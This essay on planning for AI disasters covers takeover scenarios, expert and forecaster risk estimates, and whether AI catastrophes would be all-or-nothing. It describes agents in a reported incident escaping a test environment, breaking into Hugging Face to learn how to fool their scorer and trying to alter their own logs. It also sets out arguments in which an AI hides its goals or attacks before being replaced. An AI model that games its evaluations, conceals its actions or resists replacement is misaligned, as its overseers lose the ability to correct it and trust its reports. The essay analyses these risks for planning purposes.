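A takeover attempt could begin inside an AI company. Some safety researchers describe a scenario in which AI agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the monitoring that might reveal it. The agents then wait while the company gives them more of its work, including the training of newer models, which they recruit. By the time they act openly, governments and armed forces may depend on them too. In the recoverable version, people notice the attempt and defeat it. The harm before then comes partly from what the AI systems do to avoid removal, such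 as attacking power or communications. It also comes partly from the defence, since shutting down data centres and networks disrupts the hospitals and payment systems that rely on them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a much smaller aim. OpenAI had set them problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill whose designers suspected some tasks were impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended, but saw a risk that the automatic scorer would detect this. According to METR and Redwood, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

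So the incident included several early steps in the chain: escape from the test environment, coordination, concealment and an attack on an outside company. It didn't include a motive for takeover, since the agents were trying to pass a test. They were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

Early detection limits the damage, as does the AI systems' need for electricity, chips and people to maintain them. The loss would be permanent if the attempt succeeded. It could also become permanent after people appeared to have defeated the systems, if some survived and the emergency measures against them could never be safely lifted.

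### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such a swarm might exist in 6 to 12 months and be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

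Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do and did not predict that one would do it, so his claim is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Ortutay wrote "billions" in a report for the Associated Press. Even the larger figure is below the $1 trillion that corresponds to a threshold of 1 million deaths, though he expected the potential damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check whether he was right.

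His plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts thought the takeover might not be feasible. When Anthropic warned again in October, saying that such a botnet would have no central point at which to shut it off, an expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

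Vishal Misra, a professor and vice dean of computing, objected to calling the agents rogue. He told Ortutay that they had done exactly what OpenAI trained them to do, in test environments with very lax security. If he is right, better isolation would prevent many such incidents. His point is weaker evidence that the agents were harmless, because a hospital suffers the same outage whether the agents causing it have their own goals or are only trying too hard to pass a test.

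Other critics focused more on the debate and on who would control the remedy. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considered anxiety about AI rational but called the public conversation of the preceding days "absurd and irresponsible". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but did not trust the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public despite his alarm. This is a reason to have others check his claim, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

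The Hugging Face attack supports Amodei's premise about misalignment better than his prediction about capability. Hundreds of agents got into one company's servers, but the internet consists of many kinds of equipment run by thousands of separate operators, who would start disconnecting machines once they noticed an attack. But a botnet might do great harm by controlling only the systems behind a few large payment networks or cloud providers. It would be evidence for Amodei's prediction if agents kept control of outside networks for weeks while the owners tried to remove them.

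### How the list goes wrong

The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack, it arose from interactions among many agents, and it included several steps of an attempted takeover. An analyst who files it under all three headings will count it three times. The same error can inflate forecasts. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a cyber disaster at 4 per cent and the chance of a failed takeover at 2 per cent, and expects half of the failed takeovers to do their damage through cyberattacks already included in the 4 per cent. Adding the figures gives 6 per cent, but the chance of at least one of the two is 5 per cent. Events that fall under two headings can also be neglected, if the team working on cyberattacks and the team working on misaligned AI each assume that the other is handling them. It is safer to list each event once, under its cause, and to record separately how it does harm. Funders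 of hospital backups can then sort the list by kind of harm, and funders of misalignment research can sort it by cause.

"Caused by AI" can mean several things. AI agents chose to attack Hugging Face. In the attacks that the FBI described, people chose the targets and AI did much of the work. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the November 2026 outages at Microsoft platforms and several US agencies to technical faults, although anyone reading the news that month might have suspected AI. A list that doesn't separate these cases will grow with the use of AI, because some AI system will soon be present in almost every disaster. The analyst should state whether AI started each event, made it more likely or worse, or was merely present, and leave out events of the last kind.

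Vivid scenarios also crowd out ordinary ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that sensational voices had dominated the AI debate of 2023 and 2024 with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Records of ordinary incidents are more useful for planning. Among large organisations in the NCSC's review, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. One check is to pair each vivid scenario with the most ordinary event that would do the same harm. For example, a hospital can lose its computers to a swarm of AI agents or to a bad software update. If working offline backups would save its patients in both cases, the funder can buy them without deciding which cause is more likely.

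The list may also lack a whole class of disaster. A funder can check this by comparing it with a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, such as the 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts, and looking for large disasters that the first list omits. For example, none of the five scenarios here covers a dictatorship that uses AI to rule hundreds of millions of people for decades and then falls.

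## Estimating how likely each level of harm is

Forecasters can estimate the risk of a natural pandemic by counting past ones. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, counted four in the past hundred years that were large enough to kill a million people in a year. That implies a chance of about 34 per cent in any decade, but the group settled on 22 per cent after considering what has changed since. Nobody can do this for AI, because no AI disaster of that size has happened. The available figures are the opinions of experts and experienced forecasters, and they vary with the size of the harm, the deadline, the question's assumptions and who is asked.

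### Fifty deaths or more

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics over a year or two. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answers were 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a 50 per cent chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance by 2031.

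Most disasters would kill 50 people long before they did $100 billion of damage, and the crash of one airliner flown by AI could kill that many. The 62 per cent is therefore largely a forecast of events that would kill far fewer people than the 1 million a funder might use as a threshold.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This order may not hold for larger disasters, because a train crash can kill 50 people but not a million, while an engineered virus could do either.

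Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) lists a stricter question, whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. The site's users put the chance at 40 per cent.

### A million deaths

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's website, which presents the results, experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a particular risk between 2025 and 2030. They answered by dividing 100 points among five severity levels. They had to assume "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments would add no further safeguards specific to AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

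On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous AI capabilities came highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and the concentration of power at 18 per cent. The experts then answered again, assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. The top two fell to 12 per cent, level with environmental harm, while the concentration of power and the single category of inequality and unemployment were each at 11 per cent. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

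The top level of the scale covers financial and political harm as well as deaths, so none of these percentages is the chance of a million deaths. Ordinary crime could reach that level's $100 billion threshold within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, though not all of it involved AI. Inequality and environmental harm probably have high ratings more because of financial and social damage than because of sudden mass death.

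Samotsvety's question, from October 2024, is closer to what a funder needs. Six of its forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than 1 million people in any one year of the next ten. Their combined estimate was 10 per cent, but the individual estimates were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent.

One forecaster's notes show how someone could arrive at 40. The forecaster saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within the decade. With superintelligence, a million deaths seemed 70 per cent likely, and without it, 20 per cent. The overall chance is then

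0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The 70 per cent includes wars fought with AI. Someone with the same beliefs who counted only misuse and takeover attempts would get a lower total.

### The largest disasters

In LEAP's ninth wave, forecasters also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress. The figures were 1 and 5 per cent for 2050, and 0.08 and 1 per cent for 2030. The 2030 difference is about twelvefold, although the institute describes the increase as roughly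 fivefold in its headline. The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent after rapid progress.

The survey also covered political harm. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, whether or not AI is the cause.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, produced an earlier set of forecasts using the same 10 per cent threshold. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters refined their estimates in teams and competed for prizes by writing good explanations. Nobody will be able to check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The median AI expert gave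 a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap between the catastrophe and extinction figures is evidence on whether AI catastrophes would vary in severity.

The two groups had four months to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither changed the other's views much. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now useful mainly as a record of earlier opinion.

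### Why the estimates do not form one curve

The table arranges the estimates by severity, with the mildest harm first. Where it gives three deadlines, the estimates follow in the same order.

| Harm | Panel and date | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | LEAP, May–June 2026 | End of 2050 | None | Experts 62; superforecasters 70; public 35 |
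| At least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from an AI malfunction | Metaculus, running forecast | Before 2032 | None | 40 |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5 for the highest of 24 risks |
| As above | As above | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | 12 for the highest |
| Over 1 million direct deaths in one year | Samotsvety, October 2024 | Within ten years | None | 10 (individuals 1 to 40) |
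| Over 10 per cent of humanity within five years | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow progress | 0.08, 1, 2 |
| As above | As above | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid progress | 1, 5, 10 |
| As above | Tournament, June–October 2022 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | Experts 0.35, 5, 12; superforecasters 0.01, 0.73, 2.13 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament, June–October 2022 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | Experts 0.02, 1.1, 3; superforecasters 0.0001, 0.03, 0.38 |

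These figures are too inconsistent to be joined into a single curve that would give the chance of, say, 50 million deaths. Any event that kills 1,000 people also kills 50, so by a given date the larger event can't be more likely than the smaller. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance of an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031 for an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Metaculus users gave 40 per cent, with almost the same deadline, to an event that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from just one of their 24 risks.

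Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That may help to explain why the tournament's AI experts gave a figure of 12 per cent for 2100 without any assumption about progress, which is higher than LEAP's experts gave for a world of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports an extreme case, in which the 22 participants were recruited because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

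Each panel also finished before an event that could have changed its estimates. LEAP's ninth wave closed four weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Delphi study ended five months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### Adding, conditioning and averaging

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the Delphi percentages into a total risk from AI, because they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. With 18 risks at 10 per cent or more and the other six above 5, adding the percentages gives an impossible total of over 210 per cent. Treating the risks as independent gives a possible figure, but it still puts the chance that at least one turns catastrophic by 2030 at 89 per cent or more.

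The categories also overlap, so adding the figures would count some disasters more than once. The published averages show only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5 per cent, the highest single figure, and 100 per cent. Samotsvety's categories overlap by design, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

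Mixing conditional and unconditional figures is harder to spot. LEAP's "50 per cent by 2035" is conditional on a harm event happening. Without that condition, the figure is about 31 per cent. The 10 per cent for a catastrophe by 2100 is also conditional, in this case on rapid progress, so quoting it as the experts' overall forecast would overstate their concern.

To get an overall forecast, an analyst needs a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress had a 30 per cent chance and slow progress 70 per cent, the result would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 per cent. These weights are invented, and they assign no probability to anything between slow and rapid progress. An earlier LEAP question about the scenarios doesn't supply real weights, because it asked forecasters to guess what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Readers of the Forecasting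 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had misreported the answers, and it corrected the error.

The third error is to treat a panel's average as a frequency, as if 21.5 of every 100 five-year periods like this one would end in catastrophe. The average depends partly on how it is calculated. Samotsvety's six answers have a mean of 17 per cent and a median of 13 per cent, but the group used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest answers, and got 9.7 per cent.

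Even a narrow margin of error can mislead if the experts surveyed share a mistake. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, which indicates only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts.

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of rare events. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

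### How well these forecasters have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

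Later forecasts were often too low as well. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. LEAP's experts had expected faster progress than the surveyed researchers. In 2025 they saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

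Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82. That miss matters for estimates of cyberattack risk. The tournament's forecasters also overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not sceptical of all new technology.

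Forecasts of harm are not necessarily too low by the same factor. For a capable AI system to cause a million deaths, someone must misuse it or it must malfunction, defences must fail, and the damage must spread. Better AI can also help the defenders. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, even though they underestimated what it could do.

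The record justifies giving more weight to scenarios of rapid progress. By the LEAP experts' estimates, shifting all the weight from slow to rapid progress would raise the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 from 2 to 10 per cent. But the experts may already have made some of that adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that within nine months, LEAP's panellists had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Applying a full correction to their 2026 answers could therefore count the same evidence twice.

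The superforecasters' expectation of slow AI progress does not fully explain why they were less worried than the experts. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or would transform society to a similar degree. The median estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among superforecasters and from 2 to 6 per cent among experts. Even when both groups assumed the same technology, the experts' median was six times as high. The groups also disagree about what advanced AI would do and how people would respond, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

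The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risk. So neither the experts' better predictions of AI progress nor the superforecasters' record in politics gives a funder a good reason to adopt that group's risk estimates.

### A range to plan with

For a threshold of 1 million deaths, Samotsvety's 10 per cent per decade is the most suitable starting point, because it is the only estimate in the table for that many deaths and no other kind of harm. Its weaknesses are that it comes from six people in 2024, may be too high for a funder who would exclude wars fought with AI, and leaves out indirect deaths, such as those from a famine after an attack on power and transport. None of the panels gave a figure for 10 million or 100 million deaths, so a funder who wants to divide the 10 per cent among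 bands of severity has to make further assumptions.

The funder should repeat the calculation with 1 per cent and 40 per cent, the lowest and highest individual answers. If the same policy comes out best each time, there is little reason to pay for a better forecast. If the choice changes, the funder should find out which belief causes the change, such as the estimated chance of superintelligence within ten years.

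Smaller disasters will give the first sign that the estimates are wrong. Several separate AI events that each killed 50 people before 2031 would suggest that LEAP's experts had been too optimistic. Seeing no such events would be much weaker evidence that they were right, because the chance of that is 84 per cent if their implied estimate of 16 per cent is correct, and still 60 per cent if the true figure is 40 per cent.

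## Judging whether severity is all-or-nothing or graded

Two funders could agree that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing at least a million people in the next decade but disagree about the severity distribution, which is how probability spreads over outcomes from small harm to extinction. One might expect most such disasters to kill a few million people, with larger ones progressively rarer. The other might expect either minor harm or extinction, with almost nothing in between. If the second funder is right, a separate programme for recoverable disasters would have little to prevent.

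### Why the middle might be thin

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that AI may be the most urgent existential risk because an AI disaster is more likely than others to go beyond "a merely billions dead catastrophe". In the reasons Beckstead quotes, Muehlhauser expected that enough people would survive most disasters, in underground bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine, to preserve the species. But he argued that a superintelligent machine, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, could find the people it correctly recognised as threats and neutralise them.

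Muehlhauser's point explains why the worst AI disasters might leave no survivors, but not why moderate ones would be rare. Explaining their rarity takes an argument about timing, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives in *AGI Ruin*. The combined argument has four steps.

1. A misaligned AI that is too weak to defeat humanity gains nothing by attacking, because people would shut it down. It does better to hide its goals and behave well.
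2. Developers, seeing good behaviour, keep making AI more capable.
3. The AI attacks only when it is nearly certain to win.
4. Survivors could resist or build a rival AI, and they use resources that the AI wants, so it leaves nobody able to do either.

If every step holds, there is little harm before the attack and no recovery after it. Yudkowsky concludes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but they get no second attempt with a system strong enough to kill everyone. He also thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain ("if there are any survivors, you solved alignment"). In his view, anyone who managed that could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

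The argument is more convincing if AI gains power quickly, because a system that is dangerous but beatable for years has more chances to slip up. Yudkowsky's example of speed is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero could easily play any number of games, whereas an AI that needs factories, weapons or human helpers has to acquire them in the physical world.

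The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because a victorious AI might not need to kill many people. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That is about 0.01 per cent of the population, although it leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. At the same rate, a worldwide surrender would follow about 1 million deaths. The all-or-nothing argument is therefore stronger for control than for deaths. An AI may either win control permanently or lose it, but the death toll could be almost anything in either case.

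### Why disasters might stop partway

Misuse and accidents don't require an AI that can defeat humanity, so the argument about timing does not apply to them. A terrorist who gets help designing a virus has no reason to wait for superintelligence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already make biological weapons more likely. They dispute the common assumption that an attacker needs hands-on knowledge that a model cannot supply, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Making an explosive is different from making a biological weapon, so the case shows only that one determined person can sometimes learn more than experts expect.

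*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) draws the most useful distinction for misaligned AI, between decisive and major strategic advantages. An AI has a *decisive* strategic advantage, a term Sotala takes from Bostrom, if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". It has a *major* strategic advantage if they are enough to threaten society with a catastrophe, which Sotala puts at 10 million or more deaths. An AI that could release several pathogens but could not keep its data centres running afterwards would have a major advantage without a decisive one. Catastrophes of intermediate severity are rare only if AI systems pass through this stage quickly or do nothing while they are in it.

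Sotala gives a reason why an AI might attack even when it is unlikely to succeed. If two AI systems could each take over the world given enough preparation, each risks the other moving first. The best moment to attack is then the one with the highest overall chance of success, even if that chance is slim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI faces similar pressure if it expects its developers to replace it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma that could add to this pressure, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand while the AI expects them to shut it down.

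An attack with poor odds could still be an AI's best option. Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it attacks today and a 60 per cent chance if it waits a year, but a 90 per cent chance of being replaced before the year is out. Waiting gives it only a 6 per cent chance of winning (0.1 × 0.6), so it attacks now. Nine out of ten such attacks would fail, some after killing many people. If the chance of replacement were only 50 per cent, waiting would give the AI a 30 per cent chance of winning, so it would wait, and the all-or-nothing argument would apply again.

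An AI could also misjudge its chances, since there has been no earlier war between AI and humanity to estimate them from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter the records of what they had done, but investigators reconstructed much of it. This is modest evidence that AI systems act before they can avoid being caught. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and a system with long-term plans would have more to lose by being caught.

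Power might also be split among many systems. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned AIs of limited ability. Each AI suspects that a stronger one exists elsewhere and rebels despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Large numbers could also make up for limited intelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AIs with roughly human ability in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, and think a conflict between these AIs and humans could destroy humanity. But the scenario doesn't guarantee that the AIs would win, or win decisively.

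Defenders of the all-or-nothing view can accept that some AIs would attack early, but reply that people would remove these impatient systems, leaving the patient ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers some support for this reply, arguing that a deal between humans and a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over. But failed attacks would still happen, and one that killed 20 million people would be the kind of disaster a separate programme is meant to prevent.

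### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 a team at RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

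The team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave people nowhere to live,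 but the AI would have to hide the manufacture of these gases from international monitors.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible to bring about, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

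For misuse, accidents and war, the study is good evidence that severity is graded. An AI-triggered nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. The four requirements also suggest how an attack by a misaligned AI could stop partway. An AI that met all of them except the ability to operate without people might kill most of humanity and then fail as its power stations shut down.

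The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND had no reason to assume that a future AI would use only these three methods. It also argues that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. One reader fairly complained that the reply offered no concrete alternative method, but the point about control does not depend on one. RAND studied how hard it would be to kill everyone, whereas an AI could end humanity's prospects without doing so. The study therefore supports a graded distribution of deaths but provides little evidence on how often a takeover would become permanent.

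### What forecasters' ratios imply

Forecasts also let us compare AI with other dangers. The conditional extinction probability is the chance that a disaster that passes a stated lower threshold goes on to cause extinction. In the 2022 tournament, that threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity. Dividing the tournament's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the probability. The table does this with the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports.

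| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe (per cent) | Extinction (per cent) | Extinction ÷ catastrophe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Non-human causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.05 | 0.0043 | 8.6 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4 | 0.074 | 1.9 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
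| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1 | 0.0018 | 0.2 |

Combining the two kinds of pathogen gives a ratio of 0.7 per cent for pandemics as a whole. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but their ratio for AI is nearly ten times the one for nuclear war and about 27 times the one for pandemics. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that an AI catastrophe is unusually likely to kill everyone, but even the experts' forecasts imply that three out of four AI catastrophes of this size would leave survivors.

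The ratio for AI is higher for later deadlines. For superforecasters it is 1 per cent by 2030, 4 per cent by 2050 and 18 per cent by 2100. For experts it is 6, 22 and 25 per cent. This may be because forecasters expected early disasters to come mainly from misuse and accidents, and later ones to come more often from AI systems capable of a takeover. Another possible explanation is that extinction could take longer than the initial catastrophe and so miss an early deadline.

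These ratios are fragile. The person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not have the median forecast for extinction, so the ratio may not match anyone's belief. The biological figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. Among the fifth of forecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the ratio for AI by 2100 drops to 5 per cent for superforecasters and 8 per cent for experts, though that group included only five experts.

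Forecasters who answered the conditional question directly gave higher and less stable figures. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) concerns the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will kill at least 95 per cent of humanity. The median was 45 per cent with 241 forecasters, with a displayed range of 13 to 86 per cent. The median for Tamay's question was 68 per cent when 226 people had answered. At another time Metaculus listed 65 per cent for AI and 8 per cent for a biological catastrophe. The gap between the two causes is consistent with the tournament's results, but the levels aren't comparable with the tournament's, because a disaster that killed 95 per cent of people would leave about 400 million alive.

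### Why a ratio cannot reveal the shape

It is tempting to read the 25 per cent as proof of a separate lump of probability at extinction. A smooth distribution can give the same figure. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to x to the power of minus a. The number a measures how quickly larger disasters become rarer. If x becomes ten times as large, the chance falls to

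10^(−a)

of what it was. Going from the deaths of a tenth of humanity to the deaths of everyone is a tenfold increase, so the tournament's ratio can stand in for 10^(−a). The experts' 0.25 then gives an a of about 0.6, and the superforecasters' 0.18 gives about 0.75. The corresponding values are 1.7 for nuclear war and 2.2 for pandemics. A smooth tail with a low a therefore fits the AI forecasts without any special mechanism that makes disasters all-or-nothing.

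A smooth power law and a mixture both match the experts' forecasts for 2100. The table below compares a power law with a = 0.6 to an invented mixture, in which most catastrophes follow a steeper power law with a = 2 and a separate 2.9 percentage points of probability are assigned to extinction.

| Share of humanity killed | Smooth tail (per cent chance) | Mixture with a lump (per cent chance) |
|---|---|---|
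| More than 10 per cent | 12 | 12 |
| More than 20 per cent | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| More than 50 per cent | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| More than 90 per cent | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 3 | 3 |

The top and bottom rows alone do not distinguish the smooth tail from the mixture, but the two differ in how likely they make a disaster that kills more than half of humanity and leaves survivors. The chance is 1.6 per cent with the smooth tail and 0.3 per cent with the mixture, so plans for rebuilding after the worst recoverable disasters would be about five times as likely to be needed with the smooth tail.

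A power law for deaths is also less reliable near extinction. It implies that killing the last 1 per cent of people is hardly more difficult than killing the 1 per cent before them, but RAND found that the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. The value of a may also vary with the size of the catastrophe. If the 1.7 for nuclear war applied down to 10 million deaths, the superforecasters' 4 per cent would imply about 70 nuclear wars of at least that size by 2100, which nobody expects.

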